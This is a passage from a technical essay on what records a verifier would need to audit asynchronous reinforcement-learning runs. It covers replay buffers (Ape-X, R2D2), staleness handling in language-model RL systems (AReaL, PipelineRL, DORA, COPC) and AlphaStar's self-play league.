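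The main version of Ape-X uses Q-learning. For each possible action, its network q estimates the total reward if the program takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. An actor usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it acts at random to explore. Across actors, ε ranges from 0.4 to about 0.0007. Two actors with identical weights can therefore behave very differently, so a transcript has to record ε along with the policy version.

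The buffer's items are transitions, each covering three steps of play. To train on one, the learner compares its estimate with

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + γ³q(S_{t+3}, a*, θ⁻).

S and R are the states and rewards, and a* is the action that has the highest estimated value in state S_{t+3} under the current weights θ. θ⁻ is the target network, an older copy of the weights that the learner refreshes every 2,500 updates to keep training stable. The temporal-difference (TD) error, δ = G_t − q(S_t, A_t, θ), is the difference between G_t and the estimate, which the update is meant to shrink.

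An update that starts from version 7,400 thus also uses version 5,000 as its target network, whichever versions generated the data. A segment can't be replayed from a checkpoint that leaves out the target network. The formula doesn't use the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Horgan and colleagues apply no correction for off-policy data, although they acknowledge that this could in theory harm the multi-step target. An honest run of Ape-X therefore doesn't need to store those probabilities, and a verifier can't assume that they exist.

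The 360 actors in the Atari experiments together added about 12,500 transitions per second to a buffer with room for two million, and the learner made about 19 updates per second from batches of 512. At that rate the buffer replaces its contents every 163 seconds, during which the learner makes about 3,100 updates. A transition in the buffer can therefore be at most about 3,100 updates stale, not counting a short lag while the actor generates and sends it. The language-model runs by Hu and colleagues had a staleness of about four to eight.

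The learner processes 9,700 transitions per second while 12,500 arrive, so it uses each one 0.78 times on average. Because the buffer samples some transitions much more often than others, the learner uses some many times and others never. In a second set of experiments, on simulated robots, 64 actors supplied about 14,000 transitions per second and the learner processed 22,000, an average of 1.6 uses each. A transition has one behaviour policy, but its staleness changes as the learner reuses it. If version 100 of the policy generated a transition and the learner draws it at versions 150 and 2,900, its staleness is 50 and then 2,800.

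Old data doesn't seem to have harmed Ape-X much. Horgan and colleagues found that larger buffers, which keep data longer, helped slightly. They also ran 32 actors and added every transition to the buffer eight times, so that the buffer turned over as quickly as it would with 256 actors. The results were still worse than with 256 actors. Variety appears to matter more than recency, so here too developers have little incentive to shorten the lag.

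Each transition in Ape-X has a key that identifies the actor and the step. The key doesn't contain a policy version, but a small log could supply it. An actor copies the learner's weights every 400 frames (100 steps), or about every 2.8 seconds. If it logged the step and version each time, anyone could use the key to look up the version. With 360 actors, this would add about 130 log entries per second. Because a transition spans three steps, an actor can load new weights partway through one, so about 3 per cent of transitions begin under one version and end under another.

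### How the buffer chooses

Ape-X gives each transition k a priority p_k, which is the size of its TD error, and draws it with probability

P(k) = p_k^α / Σ_j p_j^α.

With α = 0 the buffer ignores priorities and draws uniformly. Ape-X uses α = 0.6, so the learner sees more of the transitions that it predicts badly. Favouring these biases the training, and a second formula partly corrects for it. *The Reactor* (2017), which describes another agent with the same kind of replay, gives the weight on a drawn transition's update as

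w_k = (1 / (N · P(k)))^β,

where N is the number of items in the buffer. Ape-X sets β to 0.4. This weight corrects for how often the buffer picks an item, whereas the importance ratio in V-trace corrects for how often a policy picks an action.

After training on a batch, the learner calculates new TD errors for its transitions and sends them back as new priorities. These errors depend on the learner's current weights, which depend on every batch so far, and earlier priorities determined those batches. The data chosen for the millionth update therefore depends on the whole history of the run. A verifier can't work out which data the learner should have used from just the weights before an update and the committed seeds, though these would be enough in lockstep training.

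The actors set the initial priorities, using their own copies of the weights. Horgan and colleagues chose this because the older method gave every new transition the highest priority so far. With hundreds of actors, the learner would have trained only on the newest data. Checking an initial priority requires the actor's version of the weights, while checking a later one requires the version the learner used to recalculate it.

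The learner also fetches up to 16 batches in advance to keep its GPU busy. The buffer may therefore sample a batch 16 updates before the learner trains on it, using priorities that don't reflect those updates. A verifier who assumed that the buffer sampled each batch immediately before its update would repeat the sampling with the wrong priorities.

### Six items and two updates

In this example, a buffer has room for six transitions, A to F in order of age, and a learner draws two per update. For simplicity, α is 1, so an item's chance of selection is its share of the total priority. The buffer lays the priorities end to end, multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by their total, and picks the item at that position. In a large buffer, a sum-tree makes this fast. As *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains, each parent in the tree stores the sum of its children, so the number of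 search steps is proportional to the logarithm of the buffer's size.

| Item | Version that generated it | Priority at first draw | Range | Priority at second draw | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 31 | 6 | 0–6 | evicted | – |
| B | 33 | 1 | 6–7 | 1 | 0–1 |
| C | 33 | 3 | 7–10 | 3 | 1–4 |
| D | 36 | 2 | 10–12 | 2 | 4–6 |
| E | 38 | 5 | 12–17 | 1 | 6–7 |
| F | 39 | 3 | 17–20 | 3 | 7–10 |
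| G | 40 | not yet in buffer | – | 4 | 10–14 |

The learner is at version 40. The first two random numbers are 0.20 and 0.70. Multiplied by the total priority of 20, they give 4 and 14, which select A and E. A's staleness is 9 and E's is 2. A's chance of selection was 0.30 and E's was 0.25. With β = 0.4 and the larger weight scaled to 1, A's part of the update is multiplied by 0.93 and E's by 1. The update produces version 41, and the new errors lower A's priority from 6 to 2 and E's from 5 to 1.

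An actor then adds G, and the buffer removes A, the oldest item, to make room. The total is now 14. The next random numbers, 0.35 and 0.80, multiplied by that total, give 4.9 and 11.2, which select D and G. The learner trains on D (staleness 5) and G (staleness 1) and produces version 42.

Suppose instead that E's error hadn't improved and its priority had stayed at 5. The total would be 18, and the same random numbers would select E and G. Or suppose that the first update went as before, but the network delayed G until after the second draw. A would still be in the buffer, the total would be 12, and the same random numbers would select C and F, neither of which is in the original batch. A committed random seed doesn't determine which data the learner uses unless the transcript also fixes the priorities and the order of events.

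### What a buffer adds to the transcript

A verifier who wants to reconstruct these choices needs the contents and priorities of the buffer at the start of a segment, and then a log in strict order:

- for each insertion, the transition's key and hash, the policy version and exploration rate behind it, and its initial priority;
- for each draw, the random numbers (or the seed that generates them), the items chosen and the update that eventually used them;
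- for each change of priority, the item, the new value and the learner's version;
- for each eviction, the items removed and the rule that selected them.

Eviction rules vary between systems, and even within Ape-X. In the Atari experiments, the buffer could temporarily exceed its limit, and every 100 updates the system removed the excess, oldest first. In the robot experiments, it removed items at random, with low-priority items more likely to be removed, so the log would need the random numbers for evictions too. The log must also cover failures. If Ape-X's replay server stops, its contents are lost, and the learner pauses until the actors have refilled it with enough data. A developer who follows this practice won't have a saved buffer for a verifier to load.

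At Ape-X's speeds, the log is fairly small. If each insertion takes 50 bytes and each draw or priority change takes 16, the log grows by just under a megabyte per second, or about 400 gigabytes over the five-day Atari run. Evictions need almost no space because they remove the oldest items first, so they can be worked out from the insertions and the buffer's size limit. A snapshot of the keys and priorities of two million items, at 12 bytes per item, takes 24 megabytes.

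*Reverb* (2021), which describes software for managing replay buffers, separates the rule for sampling items from the rule for removing them. For speed, both rules must select items using a record of past operations, not the data inside the items. A verifier with that record and the random numbers can therefore check which items the buffer chose without seeing the experience stored in them. The verifier needs that experience only to replay updates and to test whether the priorities are right.

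The verifier should test the draws and the priorities separately. In a buffer of two million items, each item occupies a thin slice of the range. If the verifier recalculated every priority with an error of 0.1 per cent in a random direction, the boundary at the middle of the range would shift by about √1,000,000 × 0.001, or one average slice. Many draws would then land on a different item, and an honest run would fail. The verifier can instead use the logged priorities and require the draws to match exactly. It can then recalculate a sample of the priorities from the relevant weights and allow a small error, as in segment replay.

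Without the priority test, a prover could run honest actors, label every transition correctly and still steer the model by inflating the priorities of a few chosen transitions. Multiplying a transition's priority by 1,000 multiplies its chance of selection by 1,000^0.6, or about 63. The correction weight reduces the effect of each use by a factor of about 5, so the transition's total influence still rises about twelvefold. Replaying the updates wouldn't expose this, because the learner did train on the logged batches.

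### R2D2 and stored memory

Ape-X's Atari network takes only a short stack of recent frames as input. R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN) adds a recurrent memory to this kind of system. To train on a stretch from the middle of an episode, its learner needs the memory's contents from the start of that stretch. The actor can save those contents with the data, but it calculated them with its own version of the weights. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) explains that the saved contents become less accurate as the learner changes the weights.

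In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski and colleagues (2019) traced this problem, which they call recurrent state staleness, to the lag between the actors' and the learner's weights. One of their remedies is burn-in. The learner first runs its current network over the opening part of the stretch, only to bring the memory up to date, and then trains on the rest. Their agent, R2D2, used a training strategy based on their experiments. It quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 Atari games and exceeded human-level performance in 52 of them.

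The update takes the saved memory as an input, and old weights produced that memory. A verifier can easily replay the update if the transcript contains the saved memory, but to check the memory, it has to load the behaviour policy and run it from the start of the episode. If the actor changed weights during the episode, the verifier has to change them at the same points. IMPALA has the same difficulty, because its actors send their starting memory with each fragment.

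A later system, R2D3, starts the memory from zeros and uses burn-in instead of saving the old memory. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) reports that saving it gave no improvement. With a zero start, a verifier can replay the update from the learner's weights and the logged stretch, and has no saved memory to check. The result comes from an agent that also learned from expert demonstrations on difficult exploration tasks, so it may not apply everywhere.

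R2D3 keeps expert demonstrations in a second buffer, and the demo ratio sets the share of each batch that comes from it. One update can therefore combine the program's own attempts with imitation of an expert. Under a limit on reinforcement learning like Shavit's, the transcript would need to record which buffer each item came from. An expert's demonstration has no policy version, so the transcript would have to document its source another way.

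## How do asynchronous systems for language models mix policy versions?

IMPALA's actors split play into short fragments, each generated by one policy version. A language model's answers vary unpredictably in length, so many developers load new weights while the model is still generating an answer. A single rollout can therefore have several behaviour policies.

### Waiting for the longest answer

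In lockstep training, the learner can't start an update until the last answer in the batch is complete. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed *AReaL* to avoid this wait. Their slides give an example in which most of a batch's answers take 10 minutes and one takes two hours. Processors that finish after 10 minutes are idle for the other 110 minutes, or 92 per cent of the time.

Very long answers occur regularly. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 99th-percentile answer length was more than ten times the median for both a public set of maths problems and a production workload at the Chinese company Meituan.

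Extra processors do little to shorten the wait. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and a processor is efficient only when it works on many answers at once. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) tested a seven-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 processor in *PipelineRL*. The model's output grew almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to 128. Near the end of a batch, each processor has only a few answers left, so it runs far below capacity.

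Some systems stay synchronous but drop unfinished answers once they have enough complete ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues object that the longest answers contain the most valuable reasoning, and that dropping them biases training towards short ones. Another workaround is to generate enough answers for many updates at once, which keeps the processors busy for longer but means that later updates use older data. Piché and colleagues found that training was stable with 32 updates per round of generation, where the last update has a staleness of 31, but diverged with 64.

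Asynchronous systems give generation and training separate processors, so neither has to wait for the slowest answer.

### AReaL's limit on staleness

AReaL, built at Tsinghua University and Ant Group, assigns three-quarters of its processors to actors and the rest to the learner. It works as follows:

1. The actors generate answers continuously.
2. A separate service scores each finished answer, for example by running unit tests on a program, and the answer goes into a buffer.
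3. The learner takes a batch from the buffer, oldest rollouts first, and trains on it. It uses each rollout only once.
4. The actors interrupt their unfinished answers, load the new weights and continue each answer from where it stopped.

A controller keeps the actors from getting too far ahead. It allows a new rollout to start only if

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η.

N is the number of rollouts so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the current version and η is the staleness limit. The brackets mean rounding down. With B = 100, i = 10 and η = 4, the controller allows 1,500 rollouts in total. The learner has already used 1,000 to reach version 10, so up to 500 can be in progress or waiting. If the learner takes them in order, the last hundred go into the update that starts from version 14, so their staleness is 4.

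The formula limits the number of rollouts but not the age of each one. If a rollout is very slow, others can finish before it, and its first tokens may be more than η versions old when the learner receives it. Fu and colleagues therefore also filter the data by staleness. To check the limit, a verifier would need a log of when each rollout started and which version was current at the time.

AReaL also changes the training objective. Ordinary PPO clips the ratio between the current policy and the behaviour policy, which pulls the current policy back towards an old and usually worse one. AReaL introduces a third policy, the proximal policy, which is the learner's weights at the start of the training step. The objective for one token becomes

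(π_prox / π_behav) · min(uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), with u = π_θ / π_prox.

If a token has probability 0.20 under the behaviour policy, 0.30 under the proximal policy and 0.33 under the current policy, ordinary PPO computes a ratio of 0.33/0.20 = 1.65. With a clipping limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage, the token contributes nothing to the gradient. AReaL's version clips u, the ratio of the current to the proximal probability, which is 1.1 here. The token therefore contributes, with a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 to account for the policy's change between generation and the start of the step. To replay the update, a verifier needs the logged behaviour probability and the weights from the start of the step, because a checkpoint from the middle of the step isn't enough.

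Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with different staleness limits. The table gives its scores on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. With a limit of zero, which amounts to lockstep training, the model scored 42.0.

| Staleness limit | Ordinary PPO | AReaL's objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
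| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Each score comes from a single training run, so the drop to 23.3 may be partly bad luck, but AReaL's objective did better at every limit. AReaL's main experiments used limits of 4 for code and 8 for maths. The limits count training steps, and each step contains several updates, so a limit of 4 allows more than four updates between generation and use.

The largest reported speed-up is 2.77 times, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that took 14.8 hours to train with asynchronous AReaL and 41.0 hours with a synchronous version. The speed-up was about 2.3 times over veRL, a separate synchronous system that took 33.6 hours. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 1.6 times over synchronous AReaL and 1.5 times over veRL. Final accuracy was within about a point of the synchronous results throughout.

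Interrupting answers accounts for only a modest part of the gain. In a separate test on four machines, it raised generation throughput by 12 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

### New weights in the middle of an answer

PipelineRL, developed mainly at ServiceNow, also loads new weights into its actors after every update without waiting for answers to finish. Engineers usually call this an in-flight weight update. The number of updates that can happen during one answer is roughly

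g_max = ⌈t_gen / t_train⌉,

where t_gen is the time needed for the longest answer, t_train is the time per update, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the longest answer takes 10 minutes and an update takes 30 seconds, its first token is about 20 updates old by the time the last one appears. Moving processors from generation to training shortens the updates, so the same answer then passes through more versions.

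Piché and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 17,000 maths problems, using 48 H100 GPUs for generation and 80 for training. PipelineRL reached the same rewards about twice as fast as a conventional system making 32 updates per round of generation. The factor of two is approximate because they estimated the conventional system's speed partly from smaller tests.

Some tokens were more than 50,000 rollouts old when the learner used them, which at 1,024 rollouts per batch is about 49 updates. Yet the data remained fairly close to on-policy. As a measure, Piché and colleagues used the effective sample size,

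ESS = (Σ w_i)² / (N · Σ w_i²),

where the w's are the importance ratios of N samples. It is 1 if all the ratios are 1. Two samples with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.8. PipelineRL's value was similar to that of a conventional system with only eight updates per round, probably because only the early tokens of an answer are very old.

### What happens to the cache

To generate a token, a language model uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from every earlier token. Actors store these in a KV cache instead of recalculating them for each new token. When new weights arrive in the middle of an answer, the cache still holds keys and values computed with the old weights.

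AReaL discards the cache and recalculates it with the new weights, which takes time, especially for long answers. PipelineRL keeps the old cache, so the new weights generate the next token partly from intermediate results computed with the old weights.

Piché and colleagues tested how much this matters. They saved a checkpoint after every update and generated answers of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next checkpoint every 64 tokens after a longer first stretch, so a full-length answer came from about 31 versions. They measured how far the answer's token probabilities differed from those of the newest version alone. The difference was small, and only slightly larger when they kept the old cache than when they recalculated it.

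However, the choice affects which versions a verifier must run. Suppose an answer's first 400 tokens come from version 10, the next 500 from version 11 and the last 300 from version 12. If the system recalculates its cache, the verifier can check token 901 by loading version 12 and feeding it the prompt and the first 900 tokens. If the system keeps its cache, the verifier has to run version 10 over the first part, version 11 over the second, and then version 12, passing the cache from each version to the next. R2D2's saved memory created the same difficulty.

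The learner processes the finished text with its own weights and reads the behaviour probabilities from the log. It doesn't use the actors' caches, so replaying an update won't show whether the actors kept or recalculated them.

The record also has to show the token at which each switch happened. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes a common way of loading weights, in which all actors pause until each has the complete new version. The pause gives a clean boundary between versions, unlike A3C's half-copied weights, but the new weights overwrite the old ones in place, so the actors no longer have the old version.

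### Labels for spans of tokens

In a system like this, a version label applies to a span of tokens rather than to a whole rollout. Suppose the learner is at version 12 when the answer above is complete, and trains on it at version 13.

| Tokens | Behaviour policy | Staleness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–400 | Version 10 | 3 |
| 401–900 | Version 11 | 2 |
| 901–1,200 | Version 12 | 1 |

Labelling all 1,200 tokens with the policy version that started the answer would mislabel 800 of them, and using the version that finished it would mislabel 900.

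Li and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, have the actor record a version number and a log-probability for every token. They define the staleness of an answer with T tokens as the average over its tokens, which they split into two parts:

staleness = (1/T) · Σ (c − v_t) + (j − c).

Here v_t is the version that generated token t, c is the learner's version when the answer is complete, and j is its version when it trains on the answer. The first part is staleness from generation, and the second is staleness from waiting. In the example, the first is (400 × 2 + 500 × 1 + 300 × 0) / 1,200 = 1.08 and the second is 13 − 12 = 1, for a total of 2.08. The average is useful for managing training, but many arrangements of versions give 2.08, so the transcript should record the spans themselves.

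Fu and colleagues prove that an answer generated by several policy versions in turn is equivalent to one sampled from a single behaviour policy. That policy might, for example, follow version 10 for the first 400 tokens and version 11 for the next 500. PPO can therefore treat the answer as having one behaviour policy, but no saved set of weights corresponds to that policy. A verifier can reconstruct it only from the separate versions and the points at which the actor switched between them.

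### DORA keeps several versions running

Meituan's system DORA keeps old policy versions running so that no answer mixes versions. Each group of processors holds one version, and every answer finishes under the version that started it. The learner begins an update as soon as it has enough finished answers, while the long unfinished ones continue on the older versions.

DORA allows at most K policy versions to be active at once. With K = 3, the active versions might be 8, 9 and 10. DORA adds version 11 only when every answer from version 8 is complete and on its way to training. It discards no answers, but one extremely long answer can eventually delay the system.

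Old versions gradually have fewer answers left to generate, so a controller keeps moving processors to newer versions. If an unfinished answer has to move to other processors, DORA sends the answer's cache with it, and the cache stays valid because the same version finishes the answer. Without the controller, generation took 2.3 times as long as in a synchronous system in a test on a 560-billion-parameter model.

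On 128 processors, DORA trained a 32-billion-parameter model 2.12 times as fast as a synchronous system and 1.11 times as fast as one that continues interrupted answers under new weights. The system that continues answers had to recalculate its cache after each update. PipelineRL keeps its cache, so the comparison doesn't show whether DORA would be faster than PipelineRL. In a 100-step test with K = 3, DORA's rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training, while the system that mixed policy versions within an answer did somewhat worse. This is weak evidence against such mixing in general, because Fu and colleagues saw no such loss in AReaL, and Hu, Liu and colleagues tested their own implementation of the competing method.

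Meituan also used DORA on 4,096 processors to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with 560 billion parameters. Generation was 3.6 times as fast as with the company's synchronous system for maths, and up to 6.2 times as fast for agentic tasks.

Of these systems, DORA has the simplest records for a verifier, since each rollout needs only one version label. When processors running an old version have spare room, the controller gives them new prompts, so a rollout that starts while version 10 is the newest may come from version 8. The verifier therefore can't work out the label from the rollout's start time, and the transcript has to include the controller's choice.

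### Trimming the queue

A staleness limit applies equally to delay from slow generation and delay from waiting, although waiting is easier to avoid. When actors produce answers faster than the learner can use them, the surplus waits in a pool and becomes one version older with each update. This surplus doesn't speed up the learner, which is already working at full capacity.

Li and colleagues use the size of the pool to decide how many answers to reject. If 400 are waiting and the target is 300, the surplus is 25 per cent, and the system moves its rejection rate gradually towards that figure. To choose which answers to reject, it gives each one the score

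waiting staleness + F · generation staleness,

and rejects those with the highest scores. F lies between 0 and 1. To set it, the system recalculates the probabilities of an answer's earlier tokens with newer weights and measures how much they have changed. If the change is small compared with that in other recent answers, F is close to 0. Without this adjustment, the system would tend to reject long answers, which often belong to harder problems.

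On maths problems, this method matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1 per cent less processor time. For the same running time, its average accuracy was 18.7 per cent higher than that of asynchronous training without rejection.

The method makes the transcript harder to check, because each rejection depends on the size of the pool, recent rejection rates and the scores of other answers. If the log leaves these out, a developer could falsely cite staleness as the reason for discarding rollouts, as with DAPO's filter. The transcript would also have to record which versions of the weights produced the recalculated probabilities.

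### Training on answers 64 updates old

In the same work, Li and colleagues varied the maximum staleness for an eight-billion-parameter model and found that higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of 8. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gets usable results from much older data by correcting a second effect of staleness.

The usual importance ratio corrects for how likely a token was under the old policy. But the token's advantage also depends on the rest of the answer, which the old policy also generated. For example, the old policy may write a sound early step in a proof, then make a mistake later and get no reward. Training then penalises the sound step, even if the current policy would have finished the proof correctly.

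COPC trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in an answer. Like V-trace, COPC uses importance ratios to adjust the differences between successive predictions, but it limits the ratios from below as well as above. When updating the policy, it ignores tokens whose ratios fall outside a separate range. The two ranges need to be chosen together, because when one correction is strong, the other generally works better if it is weaker.

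Hu, Zhou and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with tools. Its final accuracy on the 2025 AIME was similar at staleness levels from 8 to 64. Across five maths benchmarks, COPC averaged 50.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 for AReaL's objective, 45.4 for V-trace and 43.6 for PPO. A training step took 239 seconds, compared with 411 for synchronous PPO.

The results come from small models, and similar final accuracy doesn't rule out the slower early learning that Li and colleagues saw. But the results make it hard for a verifier to treat very old data as a sign of cheating. AReaL's own objective lost accuracy at a staleness of 16, while COPC still worked at 64, where the data for an update could come from any of 65 policy versions.

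### What production runs record and discard

Technical reports on recent models describe different rules for old rollouts. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), from Prime Intellect, describes updating the weights mid-generation and discarding any rollout generated with more than a set number of policy versions. The time a finished rollout spends waiting in a queue doesn't count toward this limit.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the runs that trained specialist versions of the model. The learner discards data more than one update old and waits if the right batch isn't ready. The system labels each rollout with a policy version and the training step that may use it. But it also loads new weights partway through an answer and keeps the old cache, so a single version label can't accurately describe every rollout. If the label gives the version that started the answer, the one-update limit keeps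 the error small, but a verifier who checked the later tokens against only that version could still reject an honest rollout.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai trained a model with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Training on reasoning problems was entirely on-policy. Training on agent tasks, such as software engineering and web search, was fully asynchronous because long tasks left too many processors idle in synchronous training. A single transcript of the model's development would therefore need two formats.

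In the asynchronous part of training, GLM-5's developers correct for staleness without tracking old checkpoints. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind a later version, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. An answer may come from several policy versions, so recalculating its probabilities would require a long history of checkpoints, which they call infeasible. They use the probabilities that the actor logged and ignore tokens whose importance ratio falls outside a set range, which was 0.7 to 6 in their maths experiments.

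Their objection is mainly to the overhead of recalculating probabilities during training. Storing checkpoints for a later audit would add less overhead, though not a trivial amount. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, one version takes 1.5 terabytes and 65 versions take about 98 terabytes.

Hou and colleagues also switched from generating a group of answers per prompt to generating one. Many systems compare the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, so a finished answer has to wait for the slowest in its group. With one answer per prompt, the learner can use each answer as soon as it is ready, but the advantages then come from a trained value network, whose weights the transcript must also include.

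Research systems have adopted similar methods. *Li²SAO* (2026) pauses unfinished answers, resumes them with the latest weights, logs each token's probability and discards rollouts above a maximum lag. *MOLT* (2026), a software framework for training agents, also continues interrupted answers under new weights and uses the recorded probabilities to correct for the lag. Systems commonly log these probabilities because training needs them, but keeping a full history of weights is uncommon.

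### The same weights can give different probabilities

Even a correct version number doesn't fully determine the logged probabilities. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, split the logarithm of the importance ratio into two parts:

log(π_current / μ) = log(π_current / π_old) + log(π_old / μ).

μ is the probability that the actor's software gave the token, and π_old is the probability that the learner's software gives it with the same weights. The first part comes from updates. The second comes from differences between the two programs, such as how they round numbers or which parts of the network they activate in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token.

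In the earlier clipping example, logging 0.19 instead of 0.20 removed a token from the update. A difference between the two programs could have the same effect, so an honestly logged figure can look like one the prover falsified. A verifier needs to know both the software and the weights that generated the rollout.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a baseline method's benchmark score reached about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449 when the method sent out new weights every eight updates. The score stayed near 0.30 when the method sent out new weights after every update. Their own method narrows the clipping range for tokens with unusually large ratios. It uses the ratios rather than the nominal lag because the lag doesn't account for differences between programs. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 34.8 per cent at a lag of eight and 35.8 per cent at a lag of one.

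This problem was severe for GLM-5. For each token, the model selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier entries in its cache, and some fast selection routines don't always return the same entries for the same input. With those routines, performance fell sharply after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Logging every selection would have taken an enormous amount of storage, so the model's developers switched to a slightly slower routine that always returns the same entries for the same input.

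## What does a transcript need when policies play against each other?

In the systems described so far, a single model generates each rollout, even if its weights change partway through. In self-play, a model trains by playing against copies of itself or against other models that are also training. Both sides' moves shape the game, so a rollout has at least two behaviour policies. The transcript has to record these policies and how the system chose the opponent.

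### How self-play goes in circles

Self-play gives a learner an opponent of about its own strength at every stage. But a learner that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies, with each version beating the previous one but none stronger overall. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors mostly plays rock. A learner that trains against it shifts to paper. Its next opponent is then a paper player, so it shifts to scissors, and later back to rock.

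Fictitious self-play avoids this by having the learner play all its past versions equally often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of policies converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. But the learner wastes many games on opponents it almost always beats.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), which describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar. In a simplified setup, plain self-play reached a skill rating of 1,519 and fictitious self-play reached 1,143. But plain self-play forgot more, and its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for fictitious self-play. A mixture of self-play and games against carefully chosen past versions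 did well on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a worst win rate of 71 per cent.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar trained in a league, a population of current and frozen policies. The league had twelve learners, divided among StarCraft's three races. All started from a network that imitated human players, and each regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a new player.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
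| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learners | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Purpose | Become the finished program | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past players that cause particular trouble | Current main agents, with some games against their past copies if it wins less than 20% | All past players |
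| Adds a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Returns to the imitation network | Never | After adding each copy | With 25% probability after adding a copy |

The main agents play 15 per cent of their games against troublesome players, which are past main exploiters and old main agents that the learner can no longer beat. If there are none, those games become self-play.

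The exploiters made the main agents stronger. In the simplified setup, their rating was 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both types. Exploiters can win with narrow strategies that fail against other players, so they produce many cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted the three-player cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. About three million included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

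The run lasted 44 days and created almost 900 players. Each learner used 32 of Google's TPU processors and had 16,000 matches in progress at once. The finished program ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players.

Keeping AlphaStar's 900 frozen players for an audit would take only about 200 gigabytes, since each uses 55 million weights to play, at four bytes per weight. But in 35 per cent of a main agent's games, the opponent is a current version, which the league may never freeze. Actors fetched new weights every 10 seconds, or about 380,000 times in 44 days, so saving the playing weights at every fetch would take 84 terabytes per learner and about a petabyte for all twelve.

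Resets also interrupt the chain of checkpoints, because returning an exploiter to the imitation network changes its weights by a large amount without any training. The method of Jia and colleagues, which replays the largest weight changes first, would select these changes and reject them. The transcript therefore has to mark each reset and, for league exploiters, include the random number that determined it.

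During training, the learner's value function also takes the opponent's observations as input, including parts of the map hidden from the learner. A verifier therefore needs both players' observations to replay an update.

### Choosing opponents from a table of results

AlphaStar's method for choosing past players is called prioritised fictitious self-play. Learner A plays frozen player B with probability

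f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum covers all candidates C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that A tends to lose to. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest ones. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near A's own level. Main exploiters use it, as do main agents that are struggling.

Suppose A beats three players 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. With p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games. With the alternative weighting, the shares are 18, 50 and 32 per cent.

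The win rates come from a table that a central coordinator maintains. Its entries are estimates from games played during the run, including games that extra processes play only to improve the estimates. Results from training therefore determine the opponents, which shape the next stage of training. The table also affects when exploiters add players to the league. To check the choice of opponent, a verifier needs the table as it stood when the opponent was chosen, including results from games that no learner trained on.

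A false win rate in the transcript could steer training even if every rollout were genuine. If the prover recorded a win rate of 50 per cent instead of 20 against the hardest player above, that player's share would fall from 71 to 49 per cent. A verifier with both players' weights could detect this by playing 100 new games. The measured win rate would typically be off by four or five percentage points, far less than the 30-point difference between the recorded and true rates.

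Such tables vary between recent systems. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, applies AlphaStar's rule to a limited store of a learner's own past copies. It smooths each win rate with a moving average and resets it to 50 per cent when a new copy overwrites an old one. A prover who needs the overwritten copy for an audit has to save it elsewhere.

The settings don't show the overall mix of opponents either. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trains agents for a card game, logs the share of games against fixed opponents every 100 games. The share began at 100 per cent in all its runs. It fell below half after about 3 per cent of training in one type of run, but never fell that low in another. The second type did best against outside opponents but ranked near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. Other settings differed too, but the result suggests opponents affect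 what a model learns, not just how quickly. A log of shares is a useful summary, but an audit needs the opponent's identity in every game.

### OpenAI Five and stale data

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It had one learner. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the learner's latest version played itself in 80 per cent of training games and a past version in the other 20 per cent.

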